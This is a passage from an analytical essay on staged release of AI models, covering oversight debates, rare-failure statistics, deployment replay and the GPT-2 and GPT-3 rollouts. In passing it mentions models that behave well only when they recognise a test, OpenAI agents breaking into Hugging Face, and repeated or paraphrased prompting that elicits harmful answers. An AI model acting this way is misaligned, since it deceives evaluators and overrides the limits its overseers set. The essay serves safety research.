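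People on a waitlist for a preview at least know that the product is unfinished, and they can stop using it. People in an A/B test of a chatbot may not know that their version differs from anyone else's. Bystanders are worse off, because they never chose to use the model and cannot withdraw from the trial. A user might imitate their voice with it, or an attacker might use it to break into their hospital's software.

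Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and David Lie object on behalf of bystanders in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier 2026). They accept that Anthropic seems to be acting responsibly and that giving the largest software vendors early access is sensible. But they argue that by choosing about 50 organisations for early access, a private company also chose which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. When it overlooks something in a hospital or a power grid, the consequences fall on "people who never had a say".

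Schneier and Lie also doubt that a company can judge its own model alone. Anthropic reported that its security contractors largely agreed with Mythos's severity ratings, but did not report how often Mythos flagged sound code as faulty. Without that figure, outsiders could not tell whether the published successes were typical. The two also expected Mythos, without expert help, to do worst on unusual software such as the code in medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker who knows such a field could supply the missing expertise, while Anthropic's engineers would not know enough to check. Schneier and Lie therefore want independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics and civil society.

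Some insiders share the worry about incentives. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. According to Willison, they were concerned about intense competitive pressure combined with the speed of automated AI research. If the people building the models doubt that competition will let them slow down, outsiders have little reason to trust a developer to halt its own rollout.

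Defenders can reply that somebody has to be the first to use any new system. Independent testers' tests differ from real use, as the developer's own do, and a developer that skips the small stages exposes everyone to the system at once. That is a good argument for having stages, but it does not show that the developer should decide when to move to the next. Amodei himself wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Zelikman suggested in 2019 that institutional review boards, which protect the subjects of university research, could take on some responsibility for preventing misuse. A review by outsiders before each expansion would address much of the objection and still leave room for discovery. It would also slow the release, and it would help bystanders only if the reviewers had to consider them.

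### Harms that allow no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that trial and error will not be enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system powerful enough that a failure could kill everyone. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from that one. He also expected practice on weaker systems to be insufficient, because many problems would appear only once a system was dangerous. For example, a model too weak to deceive its makers gives them no practice at catching one that can. A method developed in safe conditions would then have to work in very different ones, with no chance to correct it.

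Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, answered that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expected progress to be more gradual. He agreed that nobody gets a second attempt after the final catastrophe, but argued that researchers can still learn beforehand by building small models of the failures they fear and testing remedies with ordinary experiments. In his view, the lack of retries makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists, because nothing forces a company to solve a problem that has not yet hurt it, so it can carry on without understanding its own system.

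Christiano's reply seems right about what can be learned, but it does not by itself justify staged release, because the learning he describes can happen in a laboratory with no outside users. A release stage would add something only if a dangerous model showed warning signs in ordinary use and its developer stopped when it saw them.

Recent measurements do not settle how gradual progress will be. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. If abilities doubled every 4.7 months, they would nearly quadruple during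 a staged release as long as GPT-2's, which took nine months. Even smooth progress could therefore leave too little time to apply the lessons of one model to the next.

A small preview could also fail to expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Supporters of staged release reply that a model is much less likely to mistake real use for a test, which is partly true. But many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities, as early users of a preview tend to do. A small preview may therefore look more like a test than wide release does.

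Staged release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. Supporters can extend the idea by treating internal use as a stage, with its own limits and a rule for stopping. The incident partly fits Christiano's view, since people survived a serious failure and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards. It also partly fits Yudkowsky's, because OpenAI could not choose how large the failure would be.

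The two sides are closer on biological weapons than they seem. Zhang, who wanted GPT-2 published, would restrict dangerous biological knowledge, and Amodei wants tests before release. Neither would give a few hundred users a possibly lethal capability in order to learn its effects. Supporters of staged release can agree, as long as they treat staged release as a way to find faults that people can survive and repair.

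### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much say bystanders should have. Much of the rest depends on facts that people can check:

1. **What can a small trial detect?** A few hundred people will probably notice a fault that appears every day. They may never meet one that appears once in a million conversations, or only when a hostile expert goes looking for it.
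2. **What have stages actually found?** If early users mostly confirmed what developers had already listed, Lipton and Rao were right that the delay bought little.
3. **Did developers act on what they found?** Marcus and Schneier doubt that a company with rivals and customers will stop itself. Cases in which a developer paused or reversed a release count against them, and cases in which it carried on despite clear warnings count in their favour.
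4. **Does the method hold for severe risks?** It might if dangerous models give early signs that people can survive, and if defenders use a head start to fix more than attackers can exploit.
5. **What did the wait cost, and who paid?** Anandkumar's answer was researchers without money, and Schneier's was organisations outside the chosen 50.

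## How large and how long a trial must be to catch a rare failure

What a small preview can detect is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model fails in a particular way with probability p in each session, and a failure in one session makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. A single session goes well with probability 1 − p, and n sessions all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

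1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs independently with probability p in each session, a developer that wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions needs (1 − p)^n to equal 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions therefore requires about 30,000 sessions. A preview with 1,000 users who each open five sessions a week produces 5,000 sessions a week, so it would need about six weeks.

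Medical researchers use the same calculation in reverse and call it the rule of three. If nothing goes wrong in n sessions, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) because some were claiming that their operations had no complications. After six weeks without a failure, the developer in the example knows only that the failure is probably rarer than 1 in 10,000. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a million users with the same habits would run into it about 500 times a week.

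The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can lead to poor decisions later, and recommends drawing on everything else known about the event. A developer that assumed 500 failures a week for every harm it could imagine but had never seen would never release a model. The previous model's rate of the same failure, say one in 50,000 sessions, is evidence about the new model too.

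### From a failure to a discovery

Six weeks is enough for the failure to happen, but somebody also has to notice it and tell the developer. If users report one failure in ten, the preview needs ten times as many sessions, which would take more than a year. One in ten may be optimistic. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of turns, spread across 2% of conversations, and some of those clicks were praise.

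Users may not reliably report even alarming failures. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some people given scenarios with harmful outputs skipped the thumbs-down button because they thought it was a vote, and looked for another way to complain. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), a common first reaction to a bad answer was to rephrase the question, and inexperienced users often gave up because they did not know they could send feedback. Serious harms also go unreported in medicine. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, which found that only 4% had been reported to the national monitoring programme.

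A company that hosts its own model can look for problems in conversations without waiting for users to complain. Nam and colleagues had a language model look for praise or frustration in developers' follow-up messages. It found a signal in about 8% of interactions, 13 times as many as the feedback buttons did. OpenAI uses AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to group them by theme. These methods work badly for failures that please people, because a user who believes a plausible but false answer has no reason to sound annoyed.

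A developer may also need several cases before it sees a pattern. Williams and colleagues, whose automated audit reads conversations directly, assumed that the audit would recognise a new kind of failure only after ten cases had appeared in the sample. They also wanted a 95% chance of detecting all the new kinds if there were up to ten. With these requirements, 700,000 conversations could rule out a new failure more common than about 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three alone would give 1 in 230,000.

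The table applies these requirements to the failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, with five sessions per user per week.

| What should happen, with 95% probability | Sessions needed | Preview with 1,000 users | Service with a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs once | 30,000 | 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| The failure occurs ten times | 157,000 | 31 weeks | 5 hours |
| A user reports it, if users report one failure in ten | 300,000 | 60 weeks | 10 hours |
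| A user reports it, if users report one failure in fifty | 1.5 million | 300 weeks | 2 days |

The last column complicates the usual argument for starting small, because the number of failures before the first report doesn't depend on the size of the stage. If users report one failure in ten, about ten will occur before the first report, whether 1,000 people have the model or a million. Those ten failures would take about 20 weeks in the preview and a few hours in the public service. A small stage mostly protects people after the first report, while the developer investigates. If a remedy takes a week, the preview will probably produce no further failures, and the public service will produce about 500. If the developer can roll back within an hour, even the public service will produce only about three more. Small stages are most useful when developers react slowly, or when even a handful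 of failures would be too many.

### Who gets early access

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) acknowledges that multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate gives the expected number of failures only if queries are independent and conditions stay fixed. Real sessions are not independent, because the same people return with the same problems. A failure might affect only one user in 2,000, perhaps because of an illness or an unusual language, but affect that person in one session out of five. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000 sessions. A preview with 30,000 sessions from 1,000 users has only a 39% chance of including such a person, and keeping it open for a year would hardly help. Spreading the same 30,000 sessions over 6,000 users for one week would raise the chance of seeing the failure to about 87%. For failures of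 this kind, recruiting more users works better than running the preview longer.

Who the early users are also matters. Developers tend to choose people they trust, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2's first 200 artists and researchers and with the roughly 20 partners in the GPT-5.6 preview. This keeps out most of the people who would misuse the model. A waitlist is more open, but the people who join one are probably more interested in technology than the average person and better at recognising a wrong answer. They may find more faults per session than the public would, but miss the faults that matter most to someone who trusts whatever the chatbot writes.

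The rule of three can show how little a trial reveals about an underrepresented group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies it to age and gender groups as well as to whole trials. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in the preview are teenagers, and they produce 600 sessions in six weeks. Even if none of those sessions shows a failure, the failure rate among teenagers could be as high as 1 in 200. Reporting only the limit for the whole preview, 1 in 10,000, would hide that. If the preview excludes minors, it gives no direct evidence about them.

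### Attackers who wait

An attacker who finds a weakness during a preview has good reason to keep it secret until wide release, when it will be more useful because more people use the model and the developer is probably watching less closely. The failure rate observed in a preview can therefore be close to zero even if attackers already know of weaknesses in the model.

Attackers can also choose how often to try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but after 10,000 attempts at each question, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Innocent-looking changes of wording also mattered. One model's chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one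 in a million to 19% after another AI paraphrased it. A preview whose users ask each question once, in their own words, will find very few of these failures.

### Failures that need time

Some failures appear only late in a conversation, as Microsoft learned from Bing chat's long sessions in 2023. For these, the developer has to count only long sessions, and a preview full of people trying out short questions may contain hardly any. If one session in 50 is long enough for the fault to appear, a trial of 30,000 sessions includes only 600 in which it could.

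Dependence on a chatbot and gradual changes of belief are even harder to catch, because the harm isn't visible in any single session. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening may see friends less often after three months, even though each conversation looks harmless. Adding users cannot make up for a short trial. When a medical study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed for how long. A two-week preview that only checks each reply for forbidden content is too short to catch these gradual harms, and it doesn't look for them.

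### Forecasting from a small test

Since a preview large enough to show a rare failure may be impractical, some researchers try to estimate the failure rate from a smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. It might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. The share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour is the question's elicitation probability. Two questions that are both refused when asked once may have very different elicitation probabilities, so this number gives more information than a pass or fail.

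Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set will usually contain worse ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score, −log(−log Q(n)), and find that for large n the score rises roughly linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest-scoring questions in a small test and extend it to estimate the elicitation probability of the worst question in a much larger set.

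To test this, they had a Claude model write 100,000 questions designed to extract instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000 questions, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that fit a model to a particular job) and forecast how often these would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

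A factor of ten is a large margin of error for a release decision, but a forecast that rough is far better than taking a clean test as proof of safety. The bigger drawback for discovery is that somebody has to name the behaviour first, so the method can show that a known danger will be more common than a small test implied, but it cannot find a danger nobody has thought of. The test questions must also resemble those users will ask. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting such questions from past use or a small beta test, so a release stage may have to supply the data for the forecast.

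Estimating the probability of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers may take tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed with importance sampling, an old statistical technique. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The technique requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions and on models that do not reason before answering.

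### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested a replay method in 2026, in which a new model answers real messages sent to an older one. An automated auditor can then search the new replies for anything odd, without a list of dangers to look for. So far this has worked on one new failure, calculator hacking, which was fairly common and which the team already knew about when it ran the search.

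OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecasts a new model's behaviour by replaying conversations. According to OpenAI's summary, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It can still detect much rarer behaviour than a preview with 1,000 people, which would need nearly four years to match a million replayed conversations. The replay also exposes nobody to the new model.

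The test of the GPT-5.4 forecasts was less clean than these figures suggest. Williams and colleagues filed their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the replay software and filed new ones on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. The March forecasts beat OpenAI's standard difficult prompts only by a margin that could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). The improved forecasts did clearly better, although their advantage shrank after the team corrected an error in the comparison. A developer deciding before the release would have had only the March forecasts.

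The method also missed a rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance, a harm that matters for long-term use. It predicted a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, slightly lower than its predecessor's, but the real rate was 32.1. Because the automated graders examined only one reply at a time, even the real rate measures how often replies encourage dependence, not how many people became dependent.

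Outsiders can run a version of this test too, because the 2023 and 2024 conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed come from WildChat, a public collection whose participants agreed to share them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. The results tracked real failure rates surprisingly well for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the types of failure most connected with agents, which carry out tasks with tools. People who volunteer their conversations may also leave out the sensitive ones, and about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages. OpenAI has tried replaying its own staff's coding sessions with simulated tools. This may reduce the errors for agents, but it requires data that outsiders do not have.

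### Replacing a stage or shortening it

When a new model is a small step beyond the old one, a replay of old conversations can largely replace a preview meant to measure how often common failures occur in ordinary chat, and it covers far more conversations in far less time. OpenAI calls replay "a complement to, not a replacement for" red teaming and other targeted tests. It also complements staged release without fully replacing it, because old messages cannot show what people will attempt once a model can do something new, and replaying one reply cannot show how a person reacts to it.

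A short stage can then check the forecast. For example, the replay underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 about twentyfold. In a sample of 30,000 replies, the developer would have expected at most one case and would have found about ten, enough to show that the forecast was badly wrong. If preview conversations averaged 5.7 turns, as those of Google's developers did, 1,000 users would produce that many replies in little more than a week. The developer would have to grade every reply automatically instead of waiting for complaints, and would need permission to read the conversations.

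With replay, a developer would no longer need a preview to count everyday errors, so it could also choose early users to find problems that replay misses. It could recruit people from groups poorly represented among its existing users, and pay skilled attackers to report weaknesses they might otherwise save for later. To detect slow harms, it would still need to follow the same people for months, asking about their lives as well as checking their conversations. Few developers would hold back a chatbot that long, so most of that work would have to continue after wide release.

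## GPT-2 in 2019: what nine months of waiting showed

The estimates above assume that a developer can read its users' conversations, or at least receive their complaints. OpenAI could do neither with GPT-2, because it published the weights at every stage and people ran the model on their own computers. It learned about GPT-2 by testing it in-house, sharing the larger versions with universities, watching public forums and noting what people built with it.

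### Four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. When it announced the model in February 2019, it listed the harms it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate. It published the version with 124 million parameters and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. The full model's writing was uneven. About half its samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes described fires burning under water.

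In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version, it first set out a plan to release the sizes one after another. It thought this version was much less open to misuse than the full model, and it believed that many groups could already train something as good. It also published about 250,000 text samples for each model and setting, including the sizes it was withholding, so outsiders could study the full model's writing before they could run the model.

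In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, along with the first results from its research partners. It said that a partner's findings or malicious use of that version might still stop it from releasing the full model. It saw nothing it considered serious enough, and in November it published the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

### Would readers believe it?

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports three experiments on whether people believe news stories written by GPT-2. Kreps is a professor of government at Cornell University, and Brundage then worked at OpenAI, which gave the team early access under a non-disclosure agreement.

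Kreps and McCain had described the first experiment in a 2019 article for Foreign Affairs, still available in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave the public version of GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. They then showed 500 people either the real story or one of the imitations. Of those who read the real story, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible imitation and 58% for the least credible. OpenAI's August summary included the 83% and 72% figures but left out the 58%.

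According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, each group had only 125 readers, all recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. With groups that small, the true gap between the real story and the best imitation could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 percentage points. Still, the experiment shows that a patient propagandist could have fooled most readers with a model anyone could already download.

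Hand-picking takes time, and OpenAI also feared floods of automatic text, so in October 2019 Kreps and McCain tested stories produced without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of the same New York Times story, and a simple program deleted stray advertisements and unfinished sentences. About 200 people per model (203, 199 and 207) read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Combined and rescaled to run from 1 to 10, the ratings averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

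One point on this scale equals one step on one of the three questions, so the full model beat the next largest by about a fifth of a step. The difference was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. OpenAI took the small gain as a reason to publish the full model. The average may understate what that model added, because a propagandist can discard weak drafts and use only the best. Of the 200 readers counted for each model, 19 gave the full model's story perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million version, though a gap that small could be chance. Nobody in this experiment read a human-written story, so the scores compare sizes of GPT-2 but do not measure how close any of them came to journalism.

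Kreps and McCain wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers often noticed mistakes and believed the story anyway. One participant pointed out that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but no participant suggested that a machine had written what they read. More reassuringly, the published paper found that reading the generated text did little to change people's views on policy. It appeared in November 2020, a year after OpenAI had released the full model.

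### Propaganda and detection

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They collected manifestos, speeches and articles from white supremacists, Marxist-Leninists, anarchists and jihadist Islamists, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model (trained it further) on each collection. They then generated about 50 passages from each copy, all beginning with the same words about the greatest danger facing the world.

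Each model picked up the vocabulary of its movement, and a program that sorted the passages by topic separated them clearly by ideology. The output sometimes strayed from that ideology. The white-supremacist model, for example, produced an attack on Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training data had repeated such arguments in order to refute them. The study showed that fine-tuning works for this purpose, but the researchers had not yet tested whether people found the passages persuasive.

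They also ran a small test of GROVER, a fake-news detector from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It flagged far fewer passages from the fine-tuned models than from ordinary GPT-2, but it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers argued that investigators would have good reason to suspect an account even if the detector flagged only one or two percent of its posts.

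OpenAI fine-tuned another language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. It tested this detector on 5,000 passages of each kind and reported accuracy of about 95%. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%, because most text that a platform checks is legitimate. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts, a detector that misjudged 5% of the human posts and 5% of the machine-written ones would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be human-written, compared with about one in eleven at 99.9% accuracy.

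An adversary could also lower the detector's 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues reported that accuracy depended heavily on how the model chose each next word, and that detectors trained on text from one method sometimes did no better than chance on text from another. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detection method fell to 76%. OpenAI concluded that platforms would have to combine detectors with human judgment and with data about accounts, such as how quickly they post.

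The other two partners were still working in November, the University of Oregon on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detecting fine-tuned text. The partnerships had taken a long time to negotiate. The agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

### What the monitoring could see

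In November OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts. Soon after the February announcement it found people discussing misuse, a few with explicit plans, but these discussions had declined by mid-May. Those involved knew little about machine learning, and OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage. Later it saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but they shared no code or instructions. Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, which extremist groups also use, but OpenAI judged the immediate risk minimal.

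The lack of evidence of misuse is fairly informative about amateurs, who tend to talk in places where OpenAI could read them. It is much less informative about states and criminal groups. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that such groups are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The partner studies make it less informative still, because if readers rarely recognised GPT-2's writing and detectors were unreliable, competent campaigns were the misuse OpenAI was least likely to notice. OpenAI also had no usage logs to check, as it would have had under hosted access.

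Later experience suggests that there really was little to find. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on the list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He also thought the consequences had so far been smaller than he and his colleagues expected.

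### The February list and what people did

The table compares OpenAI's February list with the uses and misuses that Solaiman and colleagues recorded by November, and adds one that Clark identified in 2024.

| Use or harm | Listed in February? | Seen by November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | Yes | Grammar correction by Grammarly; an online writing tool by Hugging Face |
| Chatbots | Yes | Several |
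| Translation and speech recognition | Yes | None recorded |
| Code completion | No | Deep TabNine, from July |
| Games, poetry and fiction | No | Several, including the game AI Dungeon |
| Answering medical questions | No | A proof of concept |
| Misleading news | Yes | Research experiments |
| Abusive or faked posts | Yes | Research experiments, including fake Yelp and Amazon reviews |
| Spam and phishing | Yes | Discussion without code |
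| Impersonation | Yes | None recorded |
| Low-grade content written for money | No | None recorded; it spread later |

Code completion is the best example of a surprising early use of GPT-2. Deep TabNine, built by a former OpenAI intern, suggests the next piece of a program as the programmer types. It used a version of GPT-2 trained further on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub, so the surprise was what someone thought to do with the model, more than an ability it already had. OpenAI treated the variety of early uses as a reason to expect more benefits from larger versions.

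OpenAI missed a mundane harm. Clark thinks the most disruptive use of language models so far has been mass-producing poor content because websites can earn money from it. He explains that he and his colleagues had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do, but few organisations have anything like OpenAI's skills. Misuse became common only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use.

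OpenAI had begun to see this by November 2019, when it warned in its final report that a simple public interface for producing text in bulk would let unskilled people misuse the model, a danger the February post had not mentioned. This was probably its most useful insight about harm in the nine months, although it was a forecast rather than an observation. GPT-2 still needed close human oversight to write convincing messages consistently, and OpenAI reasoned that this gave somebody an incentive to build such an interface, as others had done for making fake videos and attacking websites.

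### Whether small models foretold the large one

Releasing a weaker version first is informative only if it has the same problems as the strong one.

The 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 mostly behaved like the full model. Solaiman and colleagues tested both for gender, racial and religious bias, with at least 100 outputs for each prompt, and found no significant differences. The two models differed only in language. Given a sentence in Bangla, the full model replied in Bangla characters more often than the smaller one, although it rarely formed words. The Cornell scores rose with model size, but more slowly at larger sizes. An earlier draft of the report had noted that the smaller model sometimes wrote better than the full one, but follow-up work found the full model generally better.

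Detection was the main exception. Detectors trained on text from a large model also worked well on text from smaller ones, but detectors trained on a small model did worse on text from larger ones. A platform that built its defences using only the public versions would therefore have been less prepared for the full model than it thought. In May, OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing samples from every model size.

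OpenAI and its partners had to test the large model to learn that the small ones were a fair guide to it. People found new uses for the public versions, but most of the evidence on harm came from private experiments. The episode therefore supports giving outside researchers access to a withheld model more strongly than releasing smaller versions first.

### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but had struggled to learn how far others had got. Several groups shared OpenAI's caution. The team behind GROVER, which was both a GPT-2-style model and a detector, at first withheld the larger versions. Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models.

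Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no funding, nearly ended the staged release in June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he announced that he would publish his copy of the full model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a model slightly larger than the biggest version OpenAI had released. After talking to researchers, he decided not to publish the full model.

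In August, Brown University students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen and their colleagues released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate. Neither student had a background in language modelling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. That same month, OpenAI noted that the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the model OpenAI was still withholding.

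The delay kept a full-size model from the public for about six months. From August until November, OpenAI withheld a model similar to one people could get elsewhere. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated groups could replicate the results.

Clark suspects that the slow release led to more copies than immediate publication would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That is plausible for the students, whose article was subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", but it explains less about NVIDIA, which had its own reasons to train large models. Leahy, by contrast, had a copy ready but kept it private because of OpenAI's concerns and other researchers' arguments.

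### What the nine months bought

The staged release of GPT-2 was better at revealing unforeseen uses than unforeseen harms. The partner studies tested harms that OpenAI already feared, and provided numbers for claims that OpenAI had mostly just asserted in February. Clark now regrets that there were so few of these experiments. For example, OpenAI had warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others, but it had not tested whether the model could do this well.

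Nobody knows how many people had GPT-2 when Deep TabNine appeared, because anyone could copy the weights. In the studies of harm, a small number of paid volunteers read one story each, and researchers could have run these studies without any public release.

The findings had little effect on the schedule. In August OpenAI released a larger model and wrote in the same post that the Cornell and GROVER results made it "more cautious about releasing language models". In November it published the full model alongside evidence that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 and that detectors were not good enough. It had never set a credibility score, detection rate or number of abuses that would make it stop, so it is unclear what findings would have stopped the release. The studies did change what OpenAI published with the model, including a detector and a description of the model's biases.

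Even if the caution was excessive, as OpenAI suggested in 2025, the wait did fairly little harm. Most researchers went without the larger versions for six to nine months, and anyone who wanted to retrain the model first had to recreate its training data. Gokaslan and Cohen did so, and people were still downloading their substitute, OpenWebText, nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

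## GPT-3 and the image generators, 2020 to 2022: what early users found

With GPT-3, OpenAI switched to hosted access so it could see and stop misuse. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020, and in June it began giving approved developers access through an API in a private beta. OpenAI (2020) said it would start with a few users and widen access over time because it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology.

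OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used its API for harassment, deception, radicalisation, astroturfing or spam. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed who would use it and how risky and open-ended it was. It considered open-ended applications, which let people produce large amounts of any text they like, especially easy to misuse.

### The misuse OpenAI met

At first OpenAI aimed its guidelines and detection systems at risks it knew from research, such as misleading political text. Over the next two years it stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes other than those it had targeted. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies as examples.

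OpenAI wrote that it had either not anticipated misuses such as medical spam and racist role-play or not expected them to be so common. Spam had been on its list of banned uses since 2020, so medical spam was a known harm that turned out to be more common than expected. Racist role-play comes closer to a new harm, because a person acting out a fantasy with a machine may have neither a target, as in harassment, nor an audience, as in radicalisation. OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the misuse was new in kind, or how many developers had access when the company noticed it.

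The clearest finding from the beta was that capping the length of GPT-3's output had little effect on how often people broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI had set the cap because past propaganda campaigns relied on people writing long misleading articles by hand, and it tested the cap by letting a small number of customers generate longer text. After this pilot, it came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater danger. But OpenAI chose the customers, and they were unlikely to include a propagandist, so the pilot is better evidence about ordinary rule-breaking than about the campaigns OpenAI feared.

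OpenAI acted on much of what it learned, but admitted that it had taken longer to deal with misuse its policies did not clearly cover. It found that academic tests of language models were a poor match for the abuse it saw. Some used multiple-choice questions, for example, and some left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse. It built its own classifiers for erotic, hateful, violent and other prohibited text, and used them to clean training data. It had filtered GPT-3's data less strictly because it had thought of the model as an internal research project.

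OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist in November 2021 and said its progress with safeguards had made this possible. Tens of thousands of developers were already using its platform, so the private beta was no longer small.

### Code and step-by-step reasoning

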